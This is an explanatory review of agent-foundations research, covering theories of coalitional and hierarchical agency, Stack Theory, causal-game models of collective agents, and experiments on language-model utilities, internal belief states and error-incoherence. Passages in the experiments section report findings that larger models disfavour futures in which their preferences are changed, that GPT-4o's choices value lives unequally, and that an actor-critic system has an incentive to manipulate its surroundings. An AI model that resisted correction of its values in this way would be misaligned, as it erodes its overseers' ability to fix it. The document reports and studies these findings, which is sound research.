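Values are harder, because no later event shows that a value was wrong. Ngo turns to voting, and to Toby Newberry and Toby Ord's model of moral decisions as a parliament that draws one ballot at random. Suppose two subagents each rate their own favourite at 100, the other's at 0 and a compromise at 70. If both vote for their favourites, each can expect an average of 50, but if both vote for the compromise, each gets 70. The random draw therefore encourages them to form coalitions, but also to open with extreme demands that they can trade away. Because the draw is random, it also avoids Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no deterministic method can turn voters' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions.

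The coalitional agency hypothesis is that Ngo's two approaches lead to similar agents. He thinks that if expected utility maximisers bargained over how to make decisions, they would in many cases arrive at something like this modified active inference agent. The coalition's beliefs would be the market's prices, and its goals would be the results of its votes.

The best support for the hypothesis comes from a theorem by Andrew Critch about expected utility maximisers who disagree about the future. The efficient deal between them is to bet their influence on their predictions. If Alice gives rain a probability of 90 per cent and Bob gives it 10, and they start with equal weights, the merged agent should give Alice nine times Bob's weight if it rains. Good forecasters gain influence, much as they grow rich in a market. But the theorem only concerns beliefs, and doesn't show that bargainers would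 also choose auctions for actions or random ballots for values. Ngo calls the work vague and tentative, and he hasn't stated the hypothesis precisely enough for anyone to prove or refute it.

### Stable goals and unequal levels

Jeremy Gillen, who also works on alignment, thinks theories of agency are so flexible that they can all explain anything, and would rather compare them by whether they help people build safe AI. One requirement is that a powerful AI keep its goals when it learns facts and concepts its makers don't know. Gillen expects coalitional agency to be a bad framework for this because what happens among many imperfect agents depends on messy details, so it would be hard to prove that their coalition will keep its goals.

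This is a good reason not to build an AI as a coalition on purpose, but a weaker reason to ignore coalitions, because training may produce them anyway and people would then need to understand their instability. Gillen concedes that no other sketch of bounded agency delivers stable goals either. Another reader asked why the goals should be the stable part, since a person might accept a change in their values if they endorsed the process that caused it.

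Another criticism is that coalitions add nothing to the theory of individuals. One commenter argued that a single agent can choose to listen to others and act as their coalition would want, without being made up of them. Ngo compared this to dropping companies from economics because individuals could in principle sign separate contracts with each other. Without companies, economists would find it much harder to describe a fight over a company's hiring policy.

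J Bostock, another LessWrong user, disputes the claim that one theory can hold at every scale. Bostock suspects that selection determines how far ahead an agent plans and how widely it cooperates. A company can invest for ten years if no rival can bankrupt it sooner. Ants in a colony cooperate because selection acts on the colony as a whole. Planning horizons and the extent of cooperation differ from level to level, so a simple scale-free theory would leave out much of what people want to predict. Bostock adds that selection alone doesn't explain how millions of people come to cooperate on building a country and sending rockets to the Moon. Explaining that also requires knowing how agents at a particular scale generalise their values.

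Another reader gave more reasons to think some levels are special. The organs of an animal live or die together, so evolution favors cooperation among them far more than among separate animals. Groups need a bureaucracy once they are too large for everyone to know each other. Developers mostly train language models one at a time, on text by individual people.

A defender could answer that the same laws might hold at every level with different parameter values, including how closely the parts' fates are tied together. Bostock's examples wouldn't refute such a theory. But most of its predictions would depend on those values, and Ngo's proposal includes no method for finding them.

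### Goals in cells and companies

The biologist Levin (2019) asks in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* how a coherent individual can arise from parts that are themselves competent. He proposes defining an individual by the scale of the goals it can pursue, and calls his hypothesis about how individuals arise "Scale-Free Cognition".

*Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences*, a 2024 paper on the same approach, explains the measure, called a cognitive light cone, as the distance in space and time covered by the largest goal a system can work towards. A single cell regulates its own chemistry, so its cone is tiny. Cells that cooperate in an embryo work towards the shape of an organ, which is far larger than any of them. In cancer, cells go back to treating the rest of the body as outside environment, and their cones shrink. In a computer model of embryos, sharing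 stress signals initially widened the cells' cones. *Bioelectric networks* extends the idea to people, who start as a single egg cell and may end up pursuing planet-scale goals that nobody expects to reach in their lifetime.

Levin treats agency as a matter of degree, which he determines by finding the description of a system that gives the most prediction and control for the least effort. This makes his framework easier to test than Ngo's, and it applies to many kinds of system. But the size of a goal is a crude measure of an agent. The equipment that holds a power grid at 50 cycles a second does so across a continent, yet it is hardly a greater mind than a mouse. The light cone also doesn't explain what happens when parts with different goals disagree, which is the problem Ngo most wants to solve.

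Kulveit wants a theory that covers such conflicts. His *Hierarchical Agency*, published in 2024 as a conversation with the AI model Claude, is about agents made of other agents. He counts a group as a superagent if attributing beliefs and desires to it helps predict its behaviour, a test he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A company usually passes this test, but a crowd in a shopping centre doesn't. A superagent need not be stronger than its members, and Kulveit gives a university's tea appreciation society as an example of a weak one.

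He sets three requirements for a mathematical theory. Agents at every level must be the same kind of object, which rules out a theory where agents vote and the result is a contract rather than another agent. The objects must represent something like beliefs and goals. And the theory must describe real situations, such as a superagent that gains power at its members' expense. He hopes it could eventually express what it means for a superagent to be kind to its parts, or for an AI's values to develop fairly when training has given it conflicting drives. He compares the subject today to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers understood parts of it but nobody had found the common mathematics, though the comparison is not evidence that such mathematics exists for agency.

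A reviewer of *Hierarchical Agency* offered a toy model in which a group can lack intent even when all its members have it. The model attributes intent to a choice if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make that choice the single best one. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both choose the toss. Each player can have intent individually. For example, a player who wants the two results to differ, and believes that the other will copy any definite choice, does best by tossing. The pair can't have intent, because their joint choice gives each of the four possible results a quarter of the probability. Its expected utility is therefore the average of the four, and at least one pair of definite choices must do as well.

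### Theorems about layers and groups

Levin offers definitions and a hypothesis, Kulveit lists requirements, and Ngo sketches a theory that borrows other people's theorems. Two other projects prove theorems about levels of agency directly. The first is Stack Theory. In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, Bennett (2024) applies it to cells, computers, armies and economies.

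Stack Theory describes a system as layers, such as cells, organs and organism. A policy at any layer is a constraint on what may happen there. Its weakness is the number of ways in which the system could commit itself further without breaking the constraint, so a weak policy keeps many options open. Those options supply the vocabulary of the next layer up. If *W* stands for weakness, and the layer above has the weakest policy that still does its task correctly, Bennett's Law of the Stack amounts to

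$$W_{\text{above}}\le 2^{\,W_{\text{below}}}$$

The proof is by counting. Each option below yields at most one term above, and a statement above is a set of terms. Three options below yield at most three terms, which can form at most eight sets, so no policy above can leave more than eight options open.

Bennett concludes that a system's higher layers adapt well only if it delegates enough control to the lower ones. In a conventional computer the software learns while the hardware stays fixed, whereas living things adapt at every layer. Bennett argues that this makes living things more intelligent, in the sense that they adapt with less data and energy. He also shows that, if all the futures in which a system survives are equally likely, keeping as many of them open as possible is the same as minimising free energy. A policy compatible with 4 of 16 such futures has a free energy of 2 bits,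 and one compatible with all 16 has none.

The theorem is correct, but it does not support everything Bennett concludes from it. He writes that a higher layer can become more adaptable only if the policy of the layer below becomes weaker. The inequality implies this only when the higher layer has already reached its limit, and that limit is high, since twenty options in the lower layer allow more than a million in the higher one. The inequality also does not imply that weakening the lower layer's policy will make the higher layer more adaptable.

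Stack Theory also has a simple account of how a group falls apart. Suppose one department can work with plans 1, 2 and 3, a second with 2, 3 and 4, and a third with 3, 4 and 5. Only plan 3 suits all three. If head office forbids the first department to use plan 3, the three no longer share a plan, but the other two can still work together with plan 3 or 4. Bennett calls such breakdowns cancer-like, purely by analogy.

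Jørgensen and colleagues come closest to a definition of a collective agent. They model a group as a causal game, a diagram of who decides what and how each decision affects the rest. A decision-maker counts as an agent with a particular utility function if it responds to every change in its situation with a policy that maximises that utility. Since any behaviour maximises a constant utility function, they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in some situations.

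They then ask when a simpler model, with one agent in place of several, faithfully summarizes the detailed one. To test this, someone intervenes on the detailed system and translates the result into the simpler model's terms. The translated result must match what the simpler model predicts for the corresponding intervention. A group is a collective agent when a model that passes this test represents it as a single agent.

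A common design for AI systems that learn from rewards has two parts. An actor chooses actions, and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's objective is a high prediction and the critic's is an accurate one, so neither has the reward itself as its objective. Suppose one action brings a reward of 2 and another brings 5. The critic learns these numbers and the actor takes the second action. If someone raises the first reward to 8, the critic revises its prediction and the actor switches. Zachary Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2023 modelling the pair as a single agent that maximises reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this model is faithful, at least when the pair makes a single decision. The model explains why the whole system has an incentive to manipulate its surroundings even though standard methods find no such incentive in either part.

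Another of their theorems rules out collective agency when every part of a group follows a policy that stays the same whatever happens to the rest of the system. Such a group can't be a non-trivial agent in any faithful summary that keeps all the information the group responds to. For example, clerks who keep applying one rulebook even after a reform has made it useless do not together form an agent that adapts to reforms. This agrees with the broad idea behind Bennett's law, that a whole cannot adapt if none of its parts can.

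They also measured collective agency in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and all five suffer from the combined pollution. They then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tested whether a model that treated each country as one agent could predict the new pollution levels. They compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the original levels.

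The model's errors were 95.0 per cent smaller than the baseline's under a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves vote, which picks the level with the highest total utility and charges people for the effect of their vote on others. They were 88.6 per cent smaller under a median vote, but 9.3 per cent larger when one randomly chosen citizen decided for each country. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves result is close to guaranteed, because adding up the citizens' utilities, as Harsanyi would, gives a function of exactly the form that the model assumes for a country. The median vote is a better test because its results don't have to fit the model.

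The simulation's result for the random dictator is awkward for Ngo. The rule has the same form as the random ballot he favours for values, and it is perfectly incentive-compatible, because a citizen who might be chosen has no reason to lie. Yet countries that used it behaved least like agents, so incentive-compatibility is not enough to make a group an agent. Ngo has a partial defence, since he would use the ballot's probabilities to evaluate plans, whereas the simulation involved predicting single draws, which no model can do well.

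Both projects meet Kulveit's first requirement, since each describes every level with the same kind of object. Neither project gives its agents explicit beliefs about one another, so neither project can yet describe a company that wants more loyal employees, or employees who pretend to be loyal.

### From coalitions to webs of beliefs

Ngo's view has changed since 2025. In *On Goal-Models*, from February 2026, he replaces utility functions with goal-models. A goal-model is the same kind of thing as a model of the world, but it represents how the agent wants the world to be. A utility function scores every possible world but usually depends on a few simple features. The architect of a cathedral, by contrast, has a detailed idea of how its parts should fit together, but might be unable to say which of two failed cathedrals is better. Ngo thinks of the architect as steering towards the ideal,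 much as a guided rocket corrects its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

Steering works best near the target. A school pupil who wants to run a large company must first choose between careers, which looks more like comparing scores than steering. Ngo suggests that even this choice comes from steering, because people pick the plans that best fit their image of themselves. If many people adopt the same identity, they can act together as a "distributed agent", which is his new link between individuals and groups. He admits that the idea is undeveloped and that he doesn't know what a world-model is.

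A commenter tested part of the idea against decision transformers, which are AI systems that learn to predict what players do in recorded games. To make one play, a user has it predict the next move in a game that the player goes on to win. The system has no utility function and still plays fairly well, but it confuses signs of winning with causes of winning. If strong players give up their queen only when they are already winning, the system may learn to associate losing a queen with winning. So an agent can act on goals in the form of predictions, but it won't reliably pick the action most likely to achieve them.

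By June 2026 Ngo was describing agents as webs of beliefs, in which each belief agrees with its neighbours but not necessarily with all the others. An action is a belief that makes itself true, as when expecting to raise one's arm raises it. Goals were the hard part, and he explains why with a runner who has a race next month. She gives herself a 36 per cent chance of winning if she trains, a 4 per cent chance if she doesn't, and a 25 per cent chance of training. Her overall chance of winning is therefore 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 12 per cent.

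Active inference would represent a runner's goal of winning as an unrealistically high belief that she will win. If she fixes that belief at 28 per cent, her beliefs become consistent again when the probability that she trains rises to 75 per cent. That is an improvement, but if she wants to win, she should simply train. If she fixes the belief at 50 per cent, no probability of training makes her beliefs consistent, so she has to deceive herself about something else.

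Ngo's solution is to treat a goal as a force that pulls a belief upwards, while evidence holds other beliefs in place. Evidence fixes the 36 and 4 per cent figures, but nothing fixes the probability of training, because any belief she holds about it makes itself true. The pull therefore raises that probability towards 100 per cent, and her estimated chance of winning rises to 36 per cent, which is accurate. A fully rational agent would be the limiting case in which the pull is tiny compared with the force of the evidence, so that goals determine actions without distorting beliefs. Ngo credits this idea to the researcher davidad.

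In this picture an agent is a densely connected region of a web, and it trusts changes that come from inside the region more than changes from outside. A person, a subagent and a company would then differ only in the size and density of their region, which makes the theory more thoroughly scale-free than the version with markets and votes. But it explains less about subagents that lie or bargain, the problem that led Ngo beyond active inference. A web can also settle into a bad equilibrium. If the runner is sure that she won't train, she doesn't, and her belief is accurate. Ngo lists how a web could escape to a better equilibrium among the open problems, and so far he has an example and an analogy with forces, but no theorem.

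## Experiments, and the dispute over whether they matter

People who hear about agent foundations often ask its researchers what experiments they plan to run. Alex Altair, who works in the field, finds the question awkward and explained why in an August 2025 essay, *Agent Foundations: not really math, not really science*.

Altair works by reading mathematics and trying to prove theorems, and he has never felt that his next step should be an experiment. The powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet, and he thinks existing AI models don't show the behaviour he is trying to explain. He expects powerful agents to be deadly by default, so building one to learn from it would not be worth the risk. He also thinks researchers already have the information they need, because they know how computation and learning algorithms work and have lived among agents all their lives. Chemists, by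 contrast, could never have worked out the theory of matter from everyday observation, because too many different laws would fit it. In his view, researchers don't yet understand what follows from their knowledge, for example that many AI systems would seek power whatever their final goals. He expects to get that understanding from mathematics, as Alan Turing did with computation.

Altair is describing logical uncertainty, which experiments can sometimes resolve as well as proofs. Someone who has the blueprint of a ball-run but can't trace the mechanism can drop a ball in and see where it comes out. So even if Altair is right that no basic facts are missing, experiments might still be the quickest way to some of the answers.

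The longest reply came from a commenter who doesn't work on AI safety. The commenter pointed out that researchers can already test their theories on people and on AI models that anyone can easily question, and asked why a theory that applies to neither should be trusted about the first powerful AI. The commenter also thought an important fact was missing after all, namely how far real systems behave like agents. People fit the description in some ways but not others, and a theory of agency ought to identify which.

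Altair answered that by "experiments" he meant things like running machine-learning code, not all contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the world, and he means to apply his theory once he has one with strong claims. After more than three years he didn't have one, and he thought it might take a few more. This is a fair defence of one person's early work but not of the whole field, because some of the field's theorems already have consequences for trained systems. When Richens and colleagues tested their method for extracting world models, they found that it still worked on agents that violated its assumptions, which their proof had not shown.

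Nate Showell, another commenter, compared the field with string theory. Showell argued that researchers in both study something no experiment can reach (extreme energies in one case, idealised superintelligence in the other) and use the real world mainly as something to fit their models to. Someone in the field replied that the aim is a theory of agency in general, with testable predictions about current and near-future systems. When Showell asked to see the predictions, one researcher said they had predicted that language models would be reasonably good at Solomonoff's prediction problem without any extra training. Apparently the models are, but the researcher called this evidence very loose.

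In June 2026, the writer Fernand0 argued in *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations* against the compromise view that the field is sound but needs more empirical grounding. According to Fernand0, future textbooks either will contain a self-contained set of concepts and proofs about agency, or they won't. If they will, experiments can't improve the theory, just as building computers doesn't improve computability theory. If they won't, there is no such field, and experiments should address whatever real questions remain once people drop the confused question about agency.

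A follow-up, *Bunk in AF*, uses two fictional characters, Alice, who believes in the field, and Bob, who doesn't. They agree that the field contains a lot of bunk and that experiments would make some of it more valuable. Bob wants to rescue those parts by turning them into ordinary empirical research. Alice is glad for them to leave the field because she never thought they belonged in it. Their agreement is therefore little evidence about whether the field needs experiments.

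Fernand0's argument is about what a finished theory would look like, while Altair and his critics disagree about how to reach one. A theory can consist entirely of proofs even if its definitions were chosen because experiments showed they were useful. Fernand0 accepts that experiments may help people decide which parts of the theory to pursue but counts this as work outside the field, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about what the field includes.

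Altair's premise has weakened since he wrote, because companies have put capable AI agents into wide use. But superintelligence still doesn't exist. In a 2026 discussion of *agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, one commenter argued that experiments on superintelligence are therefore impossible, and that nobody knows whether most empirical safety work is relevant to it. Another replied that we can probably learn something about future minds from the ones people are building now. The first commenter doubted this, because an AI might invent a new kind of AI.

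That is a good reason not to assume that results will carry over, but it doesn't explain why a theory meant for any agent wouldn't apply to the agents people already use. Another participant in the discussion had ended a Tokyo talk on the field by asking why researchers weren't checking whether a chatbot updates its beliefs as an infra-Bayesian would, or finds natural abstractions. Either a success or a clear account of why the mathematics didn't help would be useful. A few experiments now bear on the theory, although people from outside the field ran most of them.

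### Whether language models have utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the preferences of 23 language models fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They then repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, giving the options in both orders. To each outcome *x* they fitted an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency, so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

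$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, the property right has an average utility of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and the model should choose the parrot 84 per cent of the time. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and the fit describes them all with 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome. The fit would be poor if the model's choices followed no consistent ranking.

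The fit improved as models got larger. Circular preferences, like the tea drinker's, became rare. The largest models had one in less than 1 per cent of all sets of three outcomes, compared with 25 per cent for a model that tossed a coin for every pair. In larger models, the value of a lottery was also closer to the probability-weighted average value of its prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

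Some of the utilities were alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, which is worrying for anyone who hopes to correct them later.

These results support the idea that capable systems come to have complete and transitive preferences even if nobody designs them to. If the rate of circular preferences had stayed near 25 per cent as models improved, it would have been hard to argue that the coherence theorems apply much to trained systems. But the experiment doesn't show that the money-pump argument explains the coherence, since as far as anyone knows these models did not learn by losing money to traders. They learned from human writing, which is full of consistent rankings. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data explains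 why different models' utilities become more alike.

Their method also hides one kind of inconsistency, because averaging the two orders makes a model that always picks the first option seem indifferent. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports how often 30 models kept the same answer when the order of a short-term and a long-term option changed. For time horizons of one to five years, several model families changed their answer on more than half of the pairs, so the order affected their answers more than the options did.

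Wording can matter as much. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which 82 models faced a vote that set their own interests against the group's. Each model answered two logically equivalent versions of the vote, 20 times each. The models chose one particular option 4.3 per cent of the time in one version and 68.8 per cent in the other. No utility function over the outcomes themselves can explain this, because the outcomes were the same in both versions. People are sensitive to framing too, so the result is stronger evidence against expected utility as a description of real agents, human or artificial, than as a standard for ideal ones.

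The most serious challenge came in June 2026 from Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first repeated the measurement on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. A panel of AI judges compared a piece written for a high-ranked outcome with one written for a low-ranked outcome, without knowing which was which.

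The judges preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Larger gaps in utility made no difference, nor did letting the models reason before they wrote essays. The prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than no prize.

The models could have done better. When the prompt urged them to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time. The prize also affected their work. When winning would fund something harmful, they wrote worse, and their work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work written for no stated prize. This makes it less likely that the models treated the whole competition as fiction, but doesn't rule it out, because training against harmful requests could have the same effect without the model weighing any consequences.

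An expected utility maximiser with the measured utilities would have tried harder if it believed the offer and could improve its chances by doing so. The result therefore counts against treating these models as maximisers of those utilities, but it doesn't show that they have no goals. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models. They also cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and what they refused to do, but didn't reliably predict how well they performed tasks.

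The fitted utilities therefore predict new choices between described outcomes, but not how much effort the agent makes. No one could have derived this from a coherence theorem, because the theorems start from an agent's preferences and don't specify which of its behaviours those preferences govern.

### Beliefs inside networks

The theorem by Richens and colleagues left open whether a capable agent has a world model inside it. Experiments on prediction come closer to an answer. They draw on computational mechanics, a theory of what an observer must track to predict a process as well as possible.

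A belief state is an observer's set of probabilities for a machine's hidden state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a machine that repeatedly prints 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1. The observer knows how the machine works but not where it is in the cycle, so each of the three positions starts with a probability of one third. If the first digit is a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit. The observer should then give a probability of two thirds that the random digit comes next and one third that the fixed 0 does. If the second digit is also a 1, it must be the random digit, so the fixed 0 comes next.

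Two belief states can give the same prediction for the next digit. The next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 both at the start and after the observer sees 0 and then 1, when the random digit comes next. But in the second case the observer also knows that the two digits after the random one will be 0 and then 1. Computational mechanics suggests that a network trained only to predict the next digit will still keep the whole belief state, not just the next-digit probabilities, because the network will need it for later predictions.

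Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on the output of similar machines. One machine has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points that an ideal observer would reach form a fractal. The network represents each stretch of text it has read as a list of 64 numbers. The researchers used linear regression to find a flat slice through this 64-dimensional space in which the network's states formed the same fractal. The fractal appeared gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to a fifth of the data and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which text, it collapsed to a point.

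To separate belief states from next-digit predictions, they used a different machine, which prints two random digits and then a third that records whether they differ, like the person who noted whether Ann's and Ben's coins matched. An ideal observer of this machine has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-digit prediction. Distances between the belief states closely matched distances between the network's internal states, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. Distances between next-digit predictions had an R² of only 0.31 with the same internal distances. The reverse result would have been strong evidence against the theory. The match appeared only when they combined all the network's layers, which makes sense because the final layer is used only to predict the next digit.

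*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that the same structure also appears in recurrent networks, an older design. This fits Wentworth and Lorell's hope that different minds will arrive at matching concepts, but it doesn't test their two conditions. It is also an easy case, because all the data comes from one small machine with a known set of hidden states.

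Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, extended the test to six ordinary language models that had not been trained on such machines. They showed each model 20,000 letters (F, Q and sometimes V) generated by one of 40 machines, 30 of which they designed for the study. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear regression could recover the correct belief state from the models' internal activity, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 for every combination of model and machine.

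For one family of machines, belief states contain the same information as next-letter predictions, so the theory implies that a search for beliefs should find nothing beyond those predictions. The search found nothing more for that family, but it did for the others. Balcells and colleagues also altered the activity that encodes the belief. Inserting an unrelated belief made the predictions much worse, while more careful alterations left them about as good as before, so the models use the belief information when they predict.

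The main model's predictions were typically about as good as predictions based on only the last three to five letters, even though the model's internal activity held enough information to do better. The smallest model often did no better than a predictor that looks at a single letter. Balcells and colleagues also chose machines that the language models could predict well. Their result therefore supports the claim that good predictors hold belief states, but it doesn't show how often language models are good predictors.

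Ordinary text is a harder test because nobody knows its hidden states in advance. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features arranged like the corners of a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Such a shape can arise by accident, so Levinson also checked whether a point's position within it helps predict the text better than any single feature does. Of 13 candidates, three passed clearly for points near the corners and four for points in the interior. Levinson calls this preliminary evidence.

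Together, these results are the best experimental support for any part of the theory, because the predictions were precise and came before the measurements. The networks have something very like the belief-tracking part of the controller in the separation principle. But they only predict, and no similar experiment has yet shown that a network holds its goals separately from its beliefs, which is the half of the principle that matters more for alignment.

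### Consistent and inconsistent errors

People who argue about misaligned AI often picture a system that pursues the wrong goal competently and consistently. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI systems fail this way or by doing things that serve no goal.

They split a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, and all of it is bias, because the model makes the same mistake every time. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has a squared error of 4, but its average is correct, so all of its error is variance. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

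Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and the models' attitudes to matters such as being switched off. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, even across different attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

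The LessWrong user RobertM disputed this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. RobertM argued that, by the paper's measure, a model whose tiny error is nearly all variance counts as highly incoherent, even though it almost always does what it is trying to do, while a rock counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM also noted that in most of the experiments, larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones. The research team conceded in a reply that the word "coherence" had confused people and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment. The paper now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

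The finding about longer reasoning also has a rival explanation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. If so, answers would vary more after longer reasoning because of the questions, whichever model was answering. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the measure mixes failures with different causes and remedies.

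Averaging can also partly fix this inconsistency. If a model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4, variance makes up 80 per cent of its error. Averaging eight independent answers cuts the variance to 0.5 and its share of the error to 33 per cent. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that variance falls in this way, but noted that an agent can't average repeated attempts at an action it can't undo.

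The main limitation for the theory of agency is that most of the tests have correct answers that a model has no reason to avoid. An AI with a stable goal of its own would usually gain nothing by getting a chemistry question wrong, so its goal wouldn't show up as bias. The questions about attitudes are more relevant. Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected, which is some evidence against a fixed wish to survive in that model. If such answers had become steadily more uniform with longer reasoning, that would have supported the picture of capable AI as a consistent maximiser.

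A commenter on RobertM's critique separated two meanings of coherence that the debate tends to conflate. One is how much work an agent can coordinate, and the other is how fully it uses its potential. Google can coordinate far more work now than when it had ten employees, but it probably also leaves more of its potential unused because its parts are more often at odds. The first kind of coherence makes an agent powerful, while the second is closer to what the money-pump arguments are about. An agent might gain the first while losing the second. Hägele and colleagues did not measure either kind.

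### Goal-like behaviour in tissue

Michael Levin's claim that cells can work together towards a goal larger than any of them also has experimental support. In 2012 Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin disturbed the development of frog embryos so that the tadpoles' jaws and gill arches had the wrong shape or position. They measured the tadpoles' faces over the first few months and found that the jaws and arches became more normal in shape and position. The misplaced structures moved along significantly different paths from the same structures in normal tadpoles.

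The tissue corrected its errors. If each structure had simply followed a fixed sequence of movements, a jaw that started too far to the left would have ended up too far to the left, which would have counted against Levin's account. One would expect a system with a goal to correct its errors, but a marble pushed up the side of a bowl also rolls back to the bottom. The experiment doesn't show that the tissue represents the correct face anywhere, and it involves no conflict between parts with different goals.

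A better test is to change the target and see whether the tissue pursues the new one. Levin's laboratory has done something close to this with flatworms, which can regrow a whole body from a piece. A brief treatment that blocks the electrical connections between cells causes some pieces to grow a head at each end. When researchers later cut these worms in plain water, the pieces grew two heads again, although their DNA had not changed. So the worm's body plan depends partly on a stored state that people can rewrite, which the marble lacks. This is still much less than Levin's theory needs, because even simple devices such as light switches store a state that people can change.

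## What the history of science suggests

Experiments have tested only parts of a theory of agency, so people debating whether the whole theory can be found often cite the history of science. Supporters point to theories that someone worked out mostly by thinking. Critics answer that people remember those theories because they succeeded.

### Turing's definition of computation

Altair's main precedent in *Agent Foundations* is Alan Turing. In the 1930s mathematicians often spoke of an "effective method", meaning a finite list of exact instructions that a person can follow with pencil and paper, without any insight, and that gives the answer after finitely many steps. Long multiplication is one example. They had no exact definition, and they needed one for the Entscheidungsproblem (German for "decision problem"), which asks for an effective method of deciding whether a given formula of basic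 logic is provable. Someone who found such a method could present it without defining the term, but proving that none exists requires an exact definition, because the proof has to rule out every possible method.

In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Turing began with a person doing a calculation, who can take in only a few symbols at once and has a limited number of states of mind. So he described a machine that reads one square of a paper tape at a time. The symbol on the square and the machine's current state determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. To add 1 to a binary number, for example, the machine starts at the right-hand end and moves left, changing each 1 to a 0, until it meets a 0 or a blank. It changes that to a 1 and stops, having turned 1011 (eleven), say, into 1100 (twelve). Turing argued that a machine of this kind can carry out any effective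 method, and proved that no such machine solves the Entscheidungsproblem.

The proof depends on the definition being right, and Turing admitted that any argument for the definition had to appeal to intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) recounts that the logician Alonzo Church had already offered two other definitions, which did not mention machines. Gödel called one of them thoroughly unsatisfactory and was persuaded only when he saw Turing's. All three definitions turned out to cover the same functions, which was further evidence for Turing's, since the agreement would be a strange coincidence if each were arbitrary. The logician Emil Post still objected to calling the result a definition, because that hid a hypothesis in need of "continual verification".

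Turing's 1936 paper addressed the Entscheidungsproblem, as its title shows, so two commenters on *Agent Foundations* were right to doubt Altair's claim that Turing was trying to understand computation in order to build better computers. Altair agreed that he wasn't confident of it. He also wrote that Turing had considerable experience with computers, which is true in the sense that a computer was then a person, and thousands of people did the job. Turing needed no experiments because he was idealising something that anyone could watch, and mathematicians already agreed about nearly every example of it. His work is a weaker precedent for a theory of agency because people don't agree on whether a thermostat or a country is an agent.

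### Shannon's measure of information

Claude Shannon's theory of information, from 1948, came after a century of telegraphy. Morse code already gave common letters short signals, and in 1928 Ralph Hartley had measured information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages. Shannon's contribution was to ask what any reasonable measure must satisfy. One of his requirements is that splitting a choice into two steps should not change the total. He proved that, apart from the choice of unit, only one formula meets all the requirements:

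$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Suppose a weather station reports sun half the time, and rain and snow a quarter of the time each. The formula gives 1.5 bits per report. Splitting the report into two steps gives the same answer, because it takes 1 bit to say whether it is sunny and, when it isn't, which is half the time, 1 more bit to say whether it is rain or snow. The station can send an average of 1.5 digits per report by using 0 for sun, 10 for rain and 11 for snow, and Shannon proved that no code can do better.

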